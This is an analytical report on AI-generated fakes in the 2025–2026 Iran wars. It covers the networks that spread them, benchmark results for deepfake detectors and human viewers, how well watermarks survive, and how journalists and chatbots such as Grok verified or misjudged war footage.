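In June 2025 the state-linked Tehran Times posted a video captioned "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". *The First AI War*, by the Canada-based Iranian fact-checking group Factnameh, traced it to an Arabic TikTok account that regularly makes AI scenes of imaginary destruction and was probably run by a hobbyist or entertainer. Other Iranian outlets published a "before and after" film of Tel Aviv that was almost entirely AI-made. Pro-government users shared an image of a downed F-35 fighter in the sand, and the claim that Iran had shot down several F-35s lasted until state television withdrew it on 10 July. Israel's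 supporters had fakes of their own, such as a video of Iranians cheering "We Love Israel!"

The same thing happened in 2026, when Iran's embassy in South Africa got 8.8 million views with a German content creator's AI song mocking Trump. Israel's foreign minister had also reposted the fake Evin Prison video.

A network's posts may reveal little about its motive. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, found two networks on X, one with 23 connected accounts and the other with 18. According to ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), the accounts exaggerated Iran's successes, posed as news outlets or parody accounts, and reposted one another heavily. Most had recently bought verification, as someone seeking payments would. Iranian embassies and a Russian diplomat shared posts from one network, as they might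 for an ally. ISD could not tell whether money or ideology drove either network, and found no further sign of state backing.

### Cheaper generators

In June 2025 the most realistic war fakes often came from Google's Veo 3, which had been out for about a month. Chopra, Itthipongmaetee and Nass (2025), in *Tech-fueled misinformation distorts Iran-Israel fighting*, report that the detection company GetReal Security linked videos of wrecked Israeli aircraft and buildings to Veo 3. Its clips normally lasted eight seconds, so GetReal's co-founder, Hany Farid, advised viewers to be suspicious of eight-second videos and of longer ones assembled from eight-second pieces. The Tehran Times had posted a clip with the Veo watermark still visible.

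By March 2026 BBC Verify was listing Veo alongside OpenAI's Sora, the Chinese model Seedance and X's own Grok. In August Alibaba released Wan3.0, which makes clips of up to 30 seconds, so Farid's eight-second rule no longer catches many fakes. High-definition video from Wan3.0 costs 20 cents a second. Google charged developers 75 cents a second for Veo 3 in July 2025, so the price of good video fell by almost three quarters in about a year, though the two models are not identical products.

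The loss of one generator hardly affects the supply of fakes. OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026 and planned to end developers' access on 24 September. ISW had found signs of both Sora and Seedance in Russian videos, and Bern expected their makers to move to Seedance or other models. The fake from Dobropillya appeared in October. New kinds of image are also being faked. By the summer of 2026 Google Earth had a tool that altered satellite pictures on request, and users were posting images of fake military sites apparently made with it.

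A fake can spread even if it wasn't made with the latest AI model. Belgian fact-checkers thought a fake of a rocket hitting Dubai's Burj Khalifa, with cartoonish smoke, came from a slightly outdated model, but it still circulated widely enough to need debunking.

### Whether more fakes mean more influence

BBC Verify found that three AI videos drew more than 100 million views across several platforms in June 2025, according to BGR's *Israel-Iran Conflict Sees Massive Surge In Fake, AI-Generated Content*. In March 2026, BBC Verify reported hundreds of millions of views for many AI videos and satellite images combined, including tens of millions for one fake of the Burj Khalifa in flames. These view counts do not show that influence grew with the number of fakes.

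The first difficulty is that a few accounts and posts draw a large share of the views. One account drew about 40% of the views of ISD's smaller network, and one channel drew more than half of the YouTube network's views. Sikora and Bodnar (2026), in *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war*, counted 896 million views for some 40,000 posts by about 150 Iranian official accounts in the war's first 50 days. The 200 posts that passed a million views made up 0.5% of the total and drew at least 22% of the views. A campaign that doubles its output therefore mostly adds posts that few people see.

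Many of the most viewed posts were not made with AI. The top post in ISD's larger network, with more than 16 million views, listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The Iranian embassy in Zimbabwe got 6.9 million views for a text post that answered Trump's demand to reopen the strait with "We've lost the keys." An AI video of missiles striking Tel Aviv, which was labelled as such, drew 11 million. ISD's billion views therefore measure the reach of two propaganda networks, and the share that came from AI content is unknown.

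Platforms also count views differently. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, even if the user scrolls past, and may count the same person again. YouTube has traditionally required some seconds of watching for longer videos, but counts its short videos as soon as they start. A total across platforms therefore has no clear unit. Even on one platform, the total depends on which accounts and dates are included. ASL19's *Inside the Influence Network of Iran’s Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026) gives 597 million views for Iranian diplomatic accounts, a third below Sikora and Bodnar's figure, which also covers officials such as the speaker of parliament.

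A view is weak evidence of attention and weaker evidence of belief. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that Iranian accounts drew 224 million views after the American strikes of June 2025 but only about 126,000 engagements, such as likes and shares, or one for every 1,800 views. By ASL19's figures, the diplomats' jokes in 2026 drew one for every 26 views. Differences in method may explain some of that gap, but it is large enough that the jokes probably did hold people's attention better. Sikora and Bodnar argue that the memes also helped audiences forget Iran's human rights abuses, but their data measure engagement, which cannot establish a change of opinion.

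PRISONBREAK's appeal to free the prisoners is the closest thing to a direct test of whether such a campaign can change what people do. One post drew 46,000 views and the others almost none, and the network failed to bring people to the prison. Yet its video of the bombing got into international news reports because it deceived a few editors at the right moment. View counts don't measure that kind of influence, and they also leave out television, where Iranian state channels broadcast both the F-35 fakes and some of the Lego videos.

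### What can be forecast about producers and reach

All three kinds of producer will almost certainly be active in the first week of the next major war, since none of them needs much money or skill any more. At least one AI-made fake will very likely draw more than ten million views in that week, as several did in both wars with Iran. One side will probably also publish openly synthetic propaganda from official accounts, which was uncommon before 2026.

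Total views are a poor target for forecasts because two or three viral items can make up most of the total, and platforms delete accounts along with the posts that a forecaster would need to count. A resolvable question should be about a single item on a named platform, as reported by a named organisation such as BBC Verify.

Attribution will usually come too late to help the public during a crisis. Citizen Lab published its findings almost four months after the Evin Prison strike. ISD published about two and a half weeks after the end of the month it studied, but did not establish a motive. Within the first month, investigators will probably identify the accounts that spread the largest fakes, but not who made most of them.

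It is easier to predict which side fakes will favour than who will make them. Most AI fakes in June 2025 favoured Iran, and Russian flag videos multiplied as the army's advance slowed. ISW was already linking those videos to stalled gains in May, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Floods Info Space With AI War Videos as Gains Stall*. Fake victories are most likely to come from an army that has few real ones to film.

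## Controlled tests of detectors, viewers and provenance marks

Someone has to recognise a fake before anyone can correct it. A newsroom or platform can run a detector, have people judge by eye, or check the file for a watermark or provenance data. In researchers' tests on files of known origin, each method fails on output from recent generators often enough to matter in a war.

### How a detector works and how researchers score it

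Developers train a detector on a large set of files labelled as real or AI-made. The software learns statistical differences between the two groups, such as patterns in the fine noise of an image or small inconsistencies between video frames. It then gives each new file a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a file counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more authentic files.

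Recall is the percentage of fakes that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the percentage of authentic files that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates on fakes and on authentic files, so guessing scores 50%. Many researchers prefer the AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't require a threshold for flagging files. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic file. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

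A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly in use. In *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), an image detector had an AUC of about 0.92 on images from one generator but flagged only 35% of them at its default threshold.

Accuracy drops on unfamiliar material because each generator leaves its own traces, and a detector learns only those in its training set. Compression and resizing also destroy much of the fine detail that contains the traces. A detector may also have learned an accidental difference between the real and fake files it trained on, as Skyra, a video detector built on a multimodal AI model, seems to have done. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Skyra. The two versions classified about three in four clips correctly when given the time of each frame, but little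 more than half when given frame numbers instead, so much of their apparent skill came from the timing of the frames.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024 and the gap it exposed

Until 2024, developers mostly tested detectors on fakes that researchers had made for testing, and AUCs close to 1 were common. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used files that had actually circulated. TrueMedia.org, a non-profit whose free detection tool served mainly journalists, gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that its users or X users had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Seven people labelled the files by tracing original sources, reading fact-checks and looking for visible signs of AI. The team's leader rechecked a tenth of the labels and disagreed with 7% to 9% of them, mostly over whether there was enough evidence to reach a verdict.

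The open-source detectors lost about half of their AUC. The best video detector fell from 0.96 on its original test data to 0.63, and several detectors were no better than guessing. Commercial products did better, and the most accurate ones classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio recordings correctly. The best image product was right about 99% of the images it flagged as fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The audio figure is probably too high, because the labellers relied partly on commercial detectors to settle doubtful recordings.

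This test is now dated, and it provides little evidence about war footage in particular. Chandra and colleagues kept only images and videos with realistic human faces, whereas wartime fakes mostly show explosions, ruined buildings and wrecked aircraft. Even after they retrained the open-source video detectors on part of the collection, accuracy was about 35% lower on videos where the manipulation was outside the face.

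### Current video generators

RA-Bench, a benchmark built by Liang and colleagues, is the closest thing to a wartime test. They collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events, then gave the first frame of each clip and a written description to nine video generators, including the Chinese models Seedance 2.0 and Kling. The generators produced 16,056 fakes. Propagandists can make fakes the same way from any news photograph.

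Seven purpose-built detectors had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 in earlier tests. On RA-Bench, their average AUC was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the generator. With the threshold set to flag 5% of real clips, they caught 3% to 8% of the fakes, about as many as random flagging would catch. Rankings did not hold either, as the detector that ranked second of six on an older benchmark ranked last of the same six on RA-Bench.

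*AIGVDBench*, the benchmark in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), shows similar results for general video-classification models. Two of them had average AUCs of 0.52 and 0.56 across eleven generators. The better one ranged from 0.72 on one generator to 0.29 on another, where it usually rated the fakes as more authentic than the real clips. Results were better in *RobustSora* (2025), where several detectors correctly classified 73% to 82% of videos in a test that included Sora 2 and Kling. That benchmark has its own training videos, which may explain much of the difference.

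Detectors miss more fakes after videos are reposted. Liang and colleagues took 150 of the real clips and their fake counterparts and simulated the effects of reposting across accounts and platforms, including re-encoding, loss of quality and added news-style graphics. Five configurations of detectors built on multimodal models caught 46% of the fakes in the original files, 30% after re-encoding alone and 1.4% after the whole sequence, when they labelled nearly every clip real. The full sequence degrades a video more than a single repost does, so the detection rate for a typical viral clip probably lies between 1.4% and 30%.

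Companies that keep retraining their detectors do much better than this. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested a detector from their own company, BitMind, which pays outside participants to compete at making and catching fakes. The April 2026 version had an AUC of 0.82 on the videos of Deepfake-Eval-2024, slightly above the 0.79 of the best commercial product in the original study. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of authentic videos, it caught only 24% of the fakes. The 24% figure is more credible than the AUC because vendors have an incentive to report flattering results.

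### Images, audio and satellite pictures

REALIS is the most thorough of the recent image tests. Gushchin and colleagues assembled 1.43 million images, with fakes from 42 generators, and wrote the prompts from descriptions of real photographs so that detectors could not succeed by recognising the subject matter. They also applied 35 kinds of processing, at five strengths, to copies of the test images. On the hardest processed set, the best existing conventional detector had an AUC of 0.55, and the best one retrained on REALIS reached 0.75. One detector that had scored 0.97 on an older benchmark scored 0.44.

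Much of this decline came from real photographs being wrongly flagged as AI-made. In the next war, such errors would put warnings on genuine pictures of a bombed street saying they might be AI-made.

Detectors' scores fall by very different amounts on newer image generators. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), a detector called B-Free scored 98.9 out of 100 on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, but 72.1 on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 60.2 on its predecessor, GPT-Image-1.5. Another detector, DeFake, scored only 80.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but fell much less, to 75.3 on GPT-Image-2 and 72.5 on GPT-Image-1.5. Nine of the twelve detector versions compared scored higher on GPT-Image-2 than on GPT-Image-1.5, so images from a newer generator are not always harder to detect.

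In *DetectZoo* (2026), fifteen image detectors did much worse on Chameleon, a set of realistic AI images made by ordinary users, than on older test sets, and many were close to chance. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) adds structured documents and mixtures of text and pictures to its test, because current generators produce these convincingly too. In a war, a forged order or casualty list can do as much damage as a fake explosion. Detection competitions now routinely include processed images. One of them, described by Boulila, Qu and Li (2026) in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, drew 511 registrations, but only 20 teams submitted a valid final entry.

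Deepfake-Eval-2024 remains useful for audio because its recordings had circulated in the real world. The retrained detectors were about 7% less accurate on languages other than English and 18% less accurate on recordings with background music, mostly because they missed more fakes. Wartime audio will often be in a language other than English and have background music.

The evidence is thinnest for satellite imagery, which newsrooms rely on heavily to check claims about strikes. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) trained detectors on about 134,000 real and AI-made satellite images, and notes that software for spotting fake faces is useless here because the cues it looks for are absent. Such datasets mostly contain fully synthetic images, but a propagandist is more likely to alter part of a real one, as someone apparently did with the fake of the American base in Bahrain. *Towards a satellite image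 manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026) is a first attempt to cover such edits, with 30 altered images and 30 authentic ones. If a detector caught 24 of the 30 altered images, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

### Chatbots as detectors

Many people now check a suspicious picture by asking a chatbot about it. Liang and colleagues tested ten multimodal models, the kind that power chatbots, on their clips. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a balanced accuracy of 63%. Its score ranged from 54% on clips from Seedance 2.0 to 75% on clips from LTX, an open-source generator. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored between 51% and 55%.

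The results for still images were similar. Gushchin and colleagues tested 18 versions of openly available models, whose median AUC was 0.63 on clean images and 0.54 on processed ones. The best model's AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.56. They analysed one multimodal model's mistakes and found that after processing it flagged more real photographs and missed fewer fakes. The video detectors in the reposting test instead shifted towards calling everything real. Forecasters can therefore expect detectors to make more mistakes on reposted material, but cannot know in advance whether false alarms or missed fakes will be more common.

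Newer chatbots may do better than the ones tested, which were given only the file. A chatbot that can search the web may find the original footage or a fact-check, although it may also find other people's wrong guesses.

### How well people do

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5% (95% confidence interval 49% to 62%), so the data could not rule out guessing. Accuracy was 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for audio, but the audio estimate is based on eight results and has an interval of 38% to 83%.

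Feedback, AI assistance and similar measures improve these figures a little, raising average accuracy to 65% in the same meta-analysis. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, found 62% accuracy in experiments that tried to improve people's detection of fake faces, and advised caution about its practical value. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of forty studies, describes the results of training as mixed.

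In newer studies that use current video models, viewers' average accuracy is no lower. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% correctly and made mistakes about equally often on real and AI-made clips. On average, they predicted their overall score accurately, but only because opposite errors cancelled out. The least accurate quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the most accurate quarter expected 64% and got 82%. People who were overconfident in their individual answers were also more willing to share the videos, though this is only a correlation.

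In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 people averaged 60% accuracy in telling AI-generated clips from real ones. They recognised 79% of the clips that one model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from text. They also mistook about half of the real nature scenes for AI.

On RA-Bench, twenty reviewers labelled 60% of the fakes as AI-made and 72% of the real clips as real. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the two, was 66%, close to Gemini's. They identified only 41% of the Seedance 2.0 clips and 45% of the Kling clips as AI-made. About 4% of the fakes, 633 clips, fooled all five people who reviewed them. Gemini's balanced accuracy on those clips was 55%, little better than guessing, so a second opinion from it would have helped little.

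The reviewers also labelled 23% of the real crisis clips as AI-made, which is more troubling for a war. Real footage of explosions and disasters is often shaky, badly lit and strange, so viewers who have learned to look for oddities will find them. Participants in all these experiments knew that some clips were fake and saw them without captions, account names or replies. Someone scrolling through a feed has that context but is seldom trying to spot fakes, so real-world accuracy could be higher or lower.

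### Whether watermarks and provenance data survive

The signed record in a C2PA file is very hard to forge while the signing keys are safe, but it is easily lost. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026) note in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* that a screenshot or a platform's routine re-encoding separates the record from the picture. Even if every camera signed its images, many of the copies people see in a war would carry no record unless platforms preserved it.

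Watermarks last longer because most routine processing leaves them readable, but they are weaker against deliberate removal. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva cite research in which moderately resourced attackers reduced the detection rates of three leading methods to below 50%. Watermarks will therefore be more reliable for detecting material from hobbyists and careless propagandists than from a competent intelligence service.

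The durability required of a mark is a matter of choice. The same paper proposes that software should still find the mark in at least 70% of files after six standard kinds of processing, with no more than one false alarm in 10,000. Its dataset for testing such schemes contains 72,000 samples. Laboratory processing only approximates what platforms do to uploads, which varies by platform.

Watermarks also affect detectors. In *RobustSora*, every model recognised 5 to 8 percentage points fewer AI videos when the watermarks were absent, so a detector's published accuracy may partly reflect marks that a propagandist's video will lack. Gushchin and colleagues warn that adding an invisible watermark to an authentic photograph may leave traces that a detector mistakes for signs of AI.

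### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

A detector's flags are more reliable when fakes are more common among the files it checks. Suppose a platform scans 100,000 clips, 5% of them synthetic, with a detector that correctly classifies 90% of the synthetic clips and 90% of the real ones. It flags 4,500 of the 5,000 fakes but also 9,500 of the 95,000 real clips, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong. If half of the clips were synthetic, the same detector would flag 45,000 fakes and 5,000 real clips, and 90% of its flags would be right.

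In general, where *s* is the synthetic share, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate:

Share of flags that are right = *rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*))

| Synthetic share of 100,000 clips | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 9,500 | 32% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 8,000 | 69% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% |

The 20% row roughly fits fact-checkers, because people send them material that already looks suspicious. AI content made up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the false war claims they checked in the two wars with Iran. A platform that scans every upload is probably nearer the top of the table, although nobody knows the true share of AI content there. A detector that is useful to a newsroom can therefore do harm if a platform uses it to label posts automatically.

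Assuming 90% accuracy on both real and fake clips is also generous. At the stricter threshold that Miyachi and Uys report for video, a detector catches 24% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real clips. In a scan of 100,000 clips, 5% of them fake, it would flag 1,200 fakes and 950 real clips, so just over half of its flags would be right, and it would miss 3,800 fakes. Viewers as accurate as the RA-Bench reviewers would flag about 3,000 fakes and 21,700 real clips, so only about one flag in eight would be right. A detector that catches 90% of fakes would need a false positive rate of about 0.5% for nine in ten of its flags to be right.

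Watermarks give different results because false alarms are so rare. If half of the fakes in the 5% mixture carry a readable mark and one authentic clip in 10,000 appears to, over 99% of the clips that appear to be marked would be fake. The absence of a mark would be much weaker evidence, lowering the chance that a clip is synthetic only from 5% to 2.6%.

### What a forecaster can take from these tests

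Without retraining, detectors are likely to do worse, on average, on generators released after their training than on the test sets their developers published. The chance of this is around 95% for any large group of open-source detectors, but perhaps 80% for one detector and one new generator, because some new generators turn out to be easy to detect.

The size of the drop is much harder to predict. DeFake lost 5 to 8 points on OpenAI's newer image models and B-Free lost 27 to 39, while one detector's AUC fell by more than half between older benchmarks and REALIS. A sensible forecast for a detector tested on a generator it was not trained on therefore ranges from almost no loss to performance no better than chance. Retraining narrows that range. On images from generators that were new to BitMind's November version, that version had an AUC of 0.84 and a later one 0.90. Vendors will probably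 recover part of the lost accuracy within months of a new generator's release, but that may be too late for the opening weeks of a war that begins soon after the release.

Average human accuracy has been the steadiest of these measures, staying close to 60% in studies of both older and newer video. It will probably remain between 50% and 65% for untrained viewers who see short clips without context. The average could hide a worse outcome, in which people accept most of the fakes from the best generators and reject a growing share of real footage.

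## How verification worked during the wars

Most of those tests gave people or software a clip and little other information. Journalists and open-source investigators, who work from public material such as posts, maps and satellite pictures, judge a video mainly by its context and usually run a detector last, if at all.

### Checking a war video step by step

The checker starts by looking for earlier copies of the video. A reverse image search such as Google Lens uses a still from it to find similar pictures online. In June 2025 a TikTok video was presented as showing Iran's largest attack on Israel. *Fact-Check Dispatch*, from Eurovision News Spotlight, the verification network of Europe's public broadcasters, describes how Maria Flannery traced it. A search turned up a near match on CNN's site, in an item about the 2003 Iraq War. CNN's video would not play, so she searched by hand and found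 footage of the bombing of Baghdad in a British news archive on YouTube. The buildings and the lighting matched. Someone had probably added the voices of shocked bystanders, who did not seem to be speaking Arabic, Hebrew or Farsi.

If no earlier copy turns up, the checker works out the place by matching buildings, signs and terrain to maps, which investigators call geolocation. For the bombed school in Minab, journalists found two Revolutionary Guard buildings next door, identifiable by their Farsi signs, and used eyewitness videos to confirm the area, according to EBU. The checker then narrows down the time using satellite pictures from before and after the event, along with local knowledge. For example, Saturday is a school day in Iran, though many users doubted that so many children would have been at the Minab school on a Saturday.

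Satellite images and video can also show what caused the damage. In Minab, satellite images pointed to a precision weapon, and Bellingcat, an open-source investigative group, compared a video of the strike with footage of an American Tomahawk missile over Tehran. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that Trump denied American involvement. According to later news reports, a US military investigation concluded that the United States was responsible. Few checks in any of the four wars have been confirmed as strongly.

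Fact-checkers also ask people who would know. In June 2025 users shared flight-tracking screenshots as proof that cargo planes were bringing Chinese weapons to Iran. France 24 asked the tracking site, Flightradar24, which explained that the aircraft icons over Iran were estimates of where the planes were heading.

An AI detector can add a little evidence after a visual check. Fact-checkers at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE saw soldiers merge into one another, vanish and reappear in a video of Iranian missile troops. They then ran a detector, which put the probability of AI at 95.94%, but the visual errors were already enough to show that the video was AI-generated. Software contributes more when a fake carries a watermark. Iran's embassy in Austria published a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag, and Google's SynthID detector showed that Google's AI had made it.

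### Which steps AI has weakened

Reverse image search has lost the most usefulness, because a newly generated video has no original to find. The Quint's *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare* reports that almost half of the claims its Indian fact-checkers handled in the first 26 days of the 2026 war used AI visuals. They saw fewer old clips than in Ukraine or Gaza. The figure covers only the claims one newsroom selected, and it is much higher than European counts suggest. A search can still expose a synthetic clip if the person presenting it as news copied it from someone else. A video said to show "America destroying Iranian nuclear reactors" had appeared four days before the American strikes, captioned as an AI video of an explosion in a city.

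Looking for visual flaws has also become less reliable. The analyst Tal Hagin told PolitiFact that experienced experts are finding fabrications harder to identify. Comparing a suspect image with real images of the same subject is more reliable. PolitiFact disproved the video of the USS Abraham Lincoln sinking by showing that the lines on its deck did not match photographs of the carrier. ASL19's *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* (2026) compared a fake picture of a damaged American radar in Qatar with an authentic satellite image of the site. This method requires existing photographs of the subject, so a fake of an aircraft carrier is easier to disprove than a fake of an ordinary street.

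Using a trusted supplier offers less protection against fake images than it used to. The agency SalamPix supplied AI-generated pictures of Iran to international newsrooms. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) admit in *Fact check* that their own employer, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, was among those that used them. Once journalists became suspicious, media houses searched their archives and found many more such pictures.

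Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026) describe authentic war photographs that people had "enhanced" with AI. Experts said the enhancements subtly distorted what had happened. Geolocation can confirm that such a scene took place, but small details may be AI-generated. A checker who relies on a face, badge or line of text in the picture could therefore be misled even though the event is real.

### Authentic images that people called fake

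On 1 March 2026 the photographer Erfan Kouchari photographed victims of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. An X user posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photographs, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and said the photographs were very likely AI-generated. A genuine forensic heatmap marks the parts of a picture that look irregular. According to *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026), two specialists said the posted heatmaps did not look genuine, and one thought AI had made them.

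Kouchari posted the original and edited versions side by side the next day. The best evidence came from a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, who had documented the same scene seconds later from another position. Both men worked for the same wire service, and Kouchari's pictures first went to a state-affiliated Iranian outlet, so opponents of the government had a reason to doubt them before any heatmap appeared.

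Eight days later an account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute attacked a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran. It used error level analysis, which maps how different parts of an image respond to compression and can sometimes reveal a pasted-in area. The account ran the test on a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons and text, so the compression patterns revealed nothing about the original. The thread drew more than 600,000 views on X.

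A genuine detector result can be just as misleading. After Netanyahu released a video of himself in a café to show that he was alive, users circulated a result from the detector Hive that gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated. Other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez suggest in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (2026) that a filter or light edit blurred the background and triggered the result.

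Blachez and colleagues at NewsGuard also ran 15 authentic photographs connected with the Iran war through five detectors. The tools wrongly labelled them AI-made in 10 of the 75 tests, or 13%. ScamAI was wrong about six of the 15, while Hive and Sightengine made no errors. Fifteen photographs are too few to rank the tools, since a detector with no errors in 15 could still wrongly flag nearly 20% of authentic photographs. But someone who wanted to discredit an authentic photograph could run it through all five tools and cite any that labelled it AI-made, which would have worked for at least six of the 15.

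NewsGuard also used AI to change the meaning of the same photographs, for example by adding a missile strike to a picture of a ship. AI or Not, which had wrongly flagged one authentic photograph, caught all 15 altered images, while Sightengine, which had raised fewer false alarms, caught five. When NewsGuard used AI only to improve the lighting and blur the background, the tools flagged between 27% and 93% of the results, so what counts as an AI image seems to vary by tool.

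### Asking a chatbot

X users can skip these steps by tagging Grok, the platform's chatbot, in a reply and asking whether a post is true. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) identified nearly 130,000 of Grok's posts about the conflict from 12 to 15 June 2025. Almost half concerned misinformation or verification.

An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport got 6.8 million views, and Grok answered questions about it 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of the answers wrongly said that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. In some answers it reported that the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

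Grok began citing the note within about a minute of its first recorded appearance and used it 67 times to reject the video. Its accuracy improved, although some answers still called the footage real. News reports could instead lead to wrong answers. When asked about an AI video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv, Grok cited accurate reports from CNN and other outlets and concluded that the video seemed real. The reports established that Iran had attacked, which made the fake video more plausible.

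Similar errors followed in 2026, including about authentic footage. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* reports that Grok identified videos of the Minab school as a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, and placed photographs of the victims' graves in Jakarta. In Spain, users relied on Grok when they accused RTVE and other outlets of publishing an old picture of the school. RTVE's fact-checkers found that Grok repeated the mistake for hours and called the media reports a hoax. The errors came at a bad time. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that X had a record day for usage on 2 March and that its owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed Grok for fact-checking.

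A chatbot's answer could also depend on the language of the question. Factnameh found that Grok, when asked in English about an AI-made missile video, described it as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date, but when asked in Arabic connected the footage with Gaza. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Factnameh that Grok bases its guess partly on the words of the question. Mahadevan recommends asking a chatbot to describe what is visible or to read any text in the picture, rather than asking "Is this real?"

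From February 2026, Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini about claims its reporters were about to debunk, then asked again after publication. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before its articles appeared. Grok and one Gemini model accepted a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real, and ChatGPT mistook a video game clip of a fighter jet for real footage. Every model that had accepted a fake photograph of an aircraft window gave the right answer once the fact-check was online, but Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

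Full Fact gives no total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown. Google objected that the trial used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to posts rather than the images themselves. Both points matter when estimating the accuracy of current chatbots. Only one of the 33 initial errors was calling authentic footage AI-made, but Full Fact mostly checks false claims, so the chatbots had few chances to make that mistake.

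### How quickly corrections arrived

Eurovision News Spotlight says a breaking story fills with old and unrelated videos after about 30 minutes, and that AI is shortening this time. This is an editors' rule of thumb, and it did not hold in the first hours of the June 2025 war. Factnameh's staff, writing for EDMO, expected the usual recycled footage from Tehran on 13 June but found none, because residents were posting so much authentic material. People wrongly called some of that material fake, including a picture of a body in the rubble that they said came from Syria.

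Corrections take much longer than 30 minutes. Each case below has a date for the disputed item and a date for a published check. The time between the two dates is an upper limit, because someone may have corrected the claim sooner.

| Disputed item | Appeared | Dated check | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of Niloofar Square | 1 March | Photographer posts originals, 2 March | 1 day |
| Footage of the Minab school | 28 February | Belgian broadcaster VRT, 2 March | 2 days |
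| Netanyahu's "six fingers" video | 13 March | VRT, 16 March | 3 days |
| New York Times photograph of Tehran | 9 March | anlen and Alimardani, 17 March | 8 days |
| AI video of USS Abraham Lincoln | 1 March | PolitiFact's comparison, 12 March | 11 days |

A correction also has to reach the people who saw the claim. Kouchari's post with the original photographs had 615 likes when he deleted it. Full Fact's results suggest that a published fact-check can also reach people who would never have visited the site, because chatbots can find it and repeat it.

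### When satellite images disappeared

Planet Labs, an American company, photographs most of the Earth's land about once a day, and its high-resolution images normally reach customers within hours, according to SpaceWar. On 2 March 2026, before the Pentagon gave details, CNN used satellite imagery to show a wrecked operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six Americans.

*Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes how satellite image suppliers then restricted access. Planet imposed a four-day delay on images of the Gulf on 6 March, then extended the delay to 14 days and included Iran on 11 March. On 4 April it began indefinitely withholding images of the region taken since 9 March, after the US government had asked all providers to do so (Shakil, 2026). Vantor, the other large American supplier, also restricted access but said it was following its own policies.

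The official concern was that Iran could use the images to choose targets. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used American suppliers' images, and Iran had satellite images of its own. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies thought a two-week delay solved the targeting problem and suspected that embarrassing revelations explained the longer ban. Even the first delay made checkers' work harder. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still dispute what happened. Bellingcat's head of research told GIJN that without recent images the group had to qualify its findings more carefully.

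Access on the ground was shrinking too. Iran blocked most Western media and nearly all communications, and Gulf governments detained dozens of people while trying to suppress pictures of Iranian drone attacks. As a result, an informal group of geolocators lost access to new videos and satellite images at the same time, Michigan Public reported in April.

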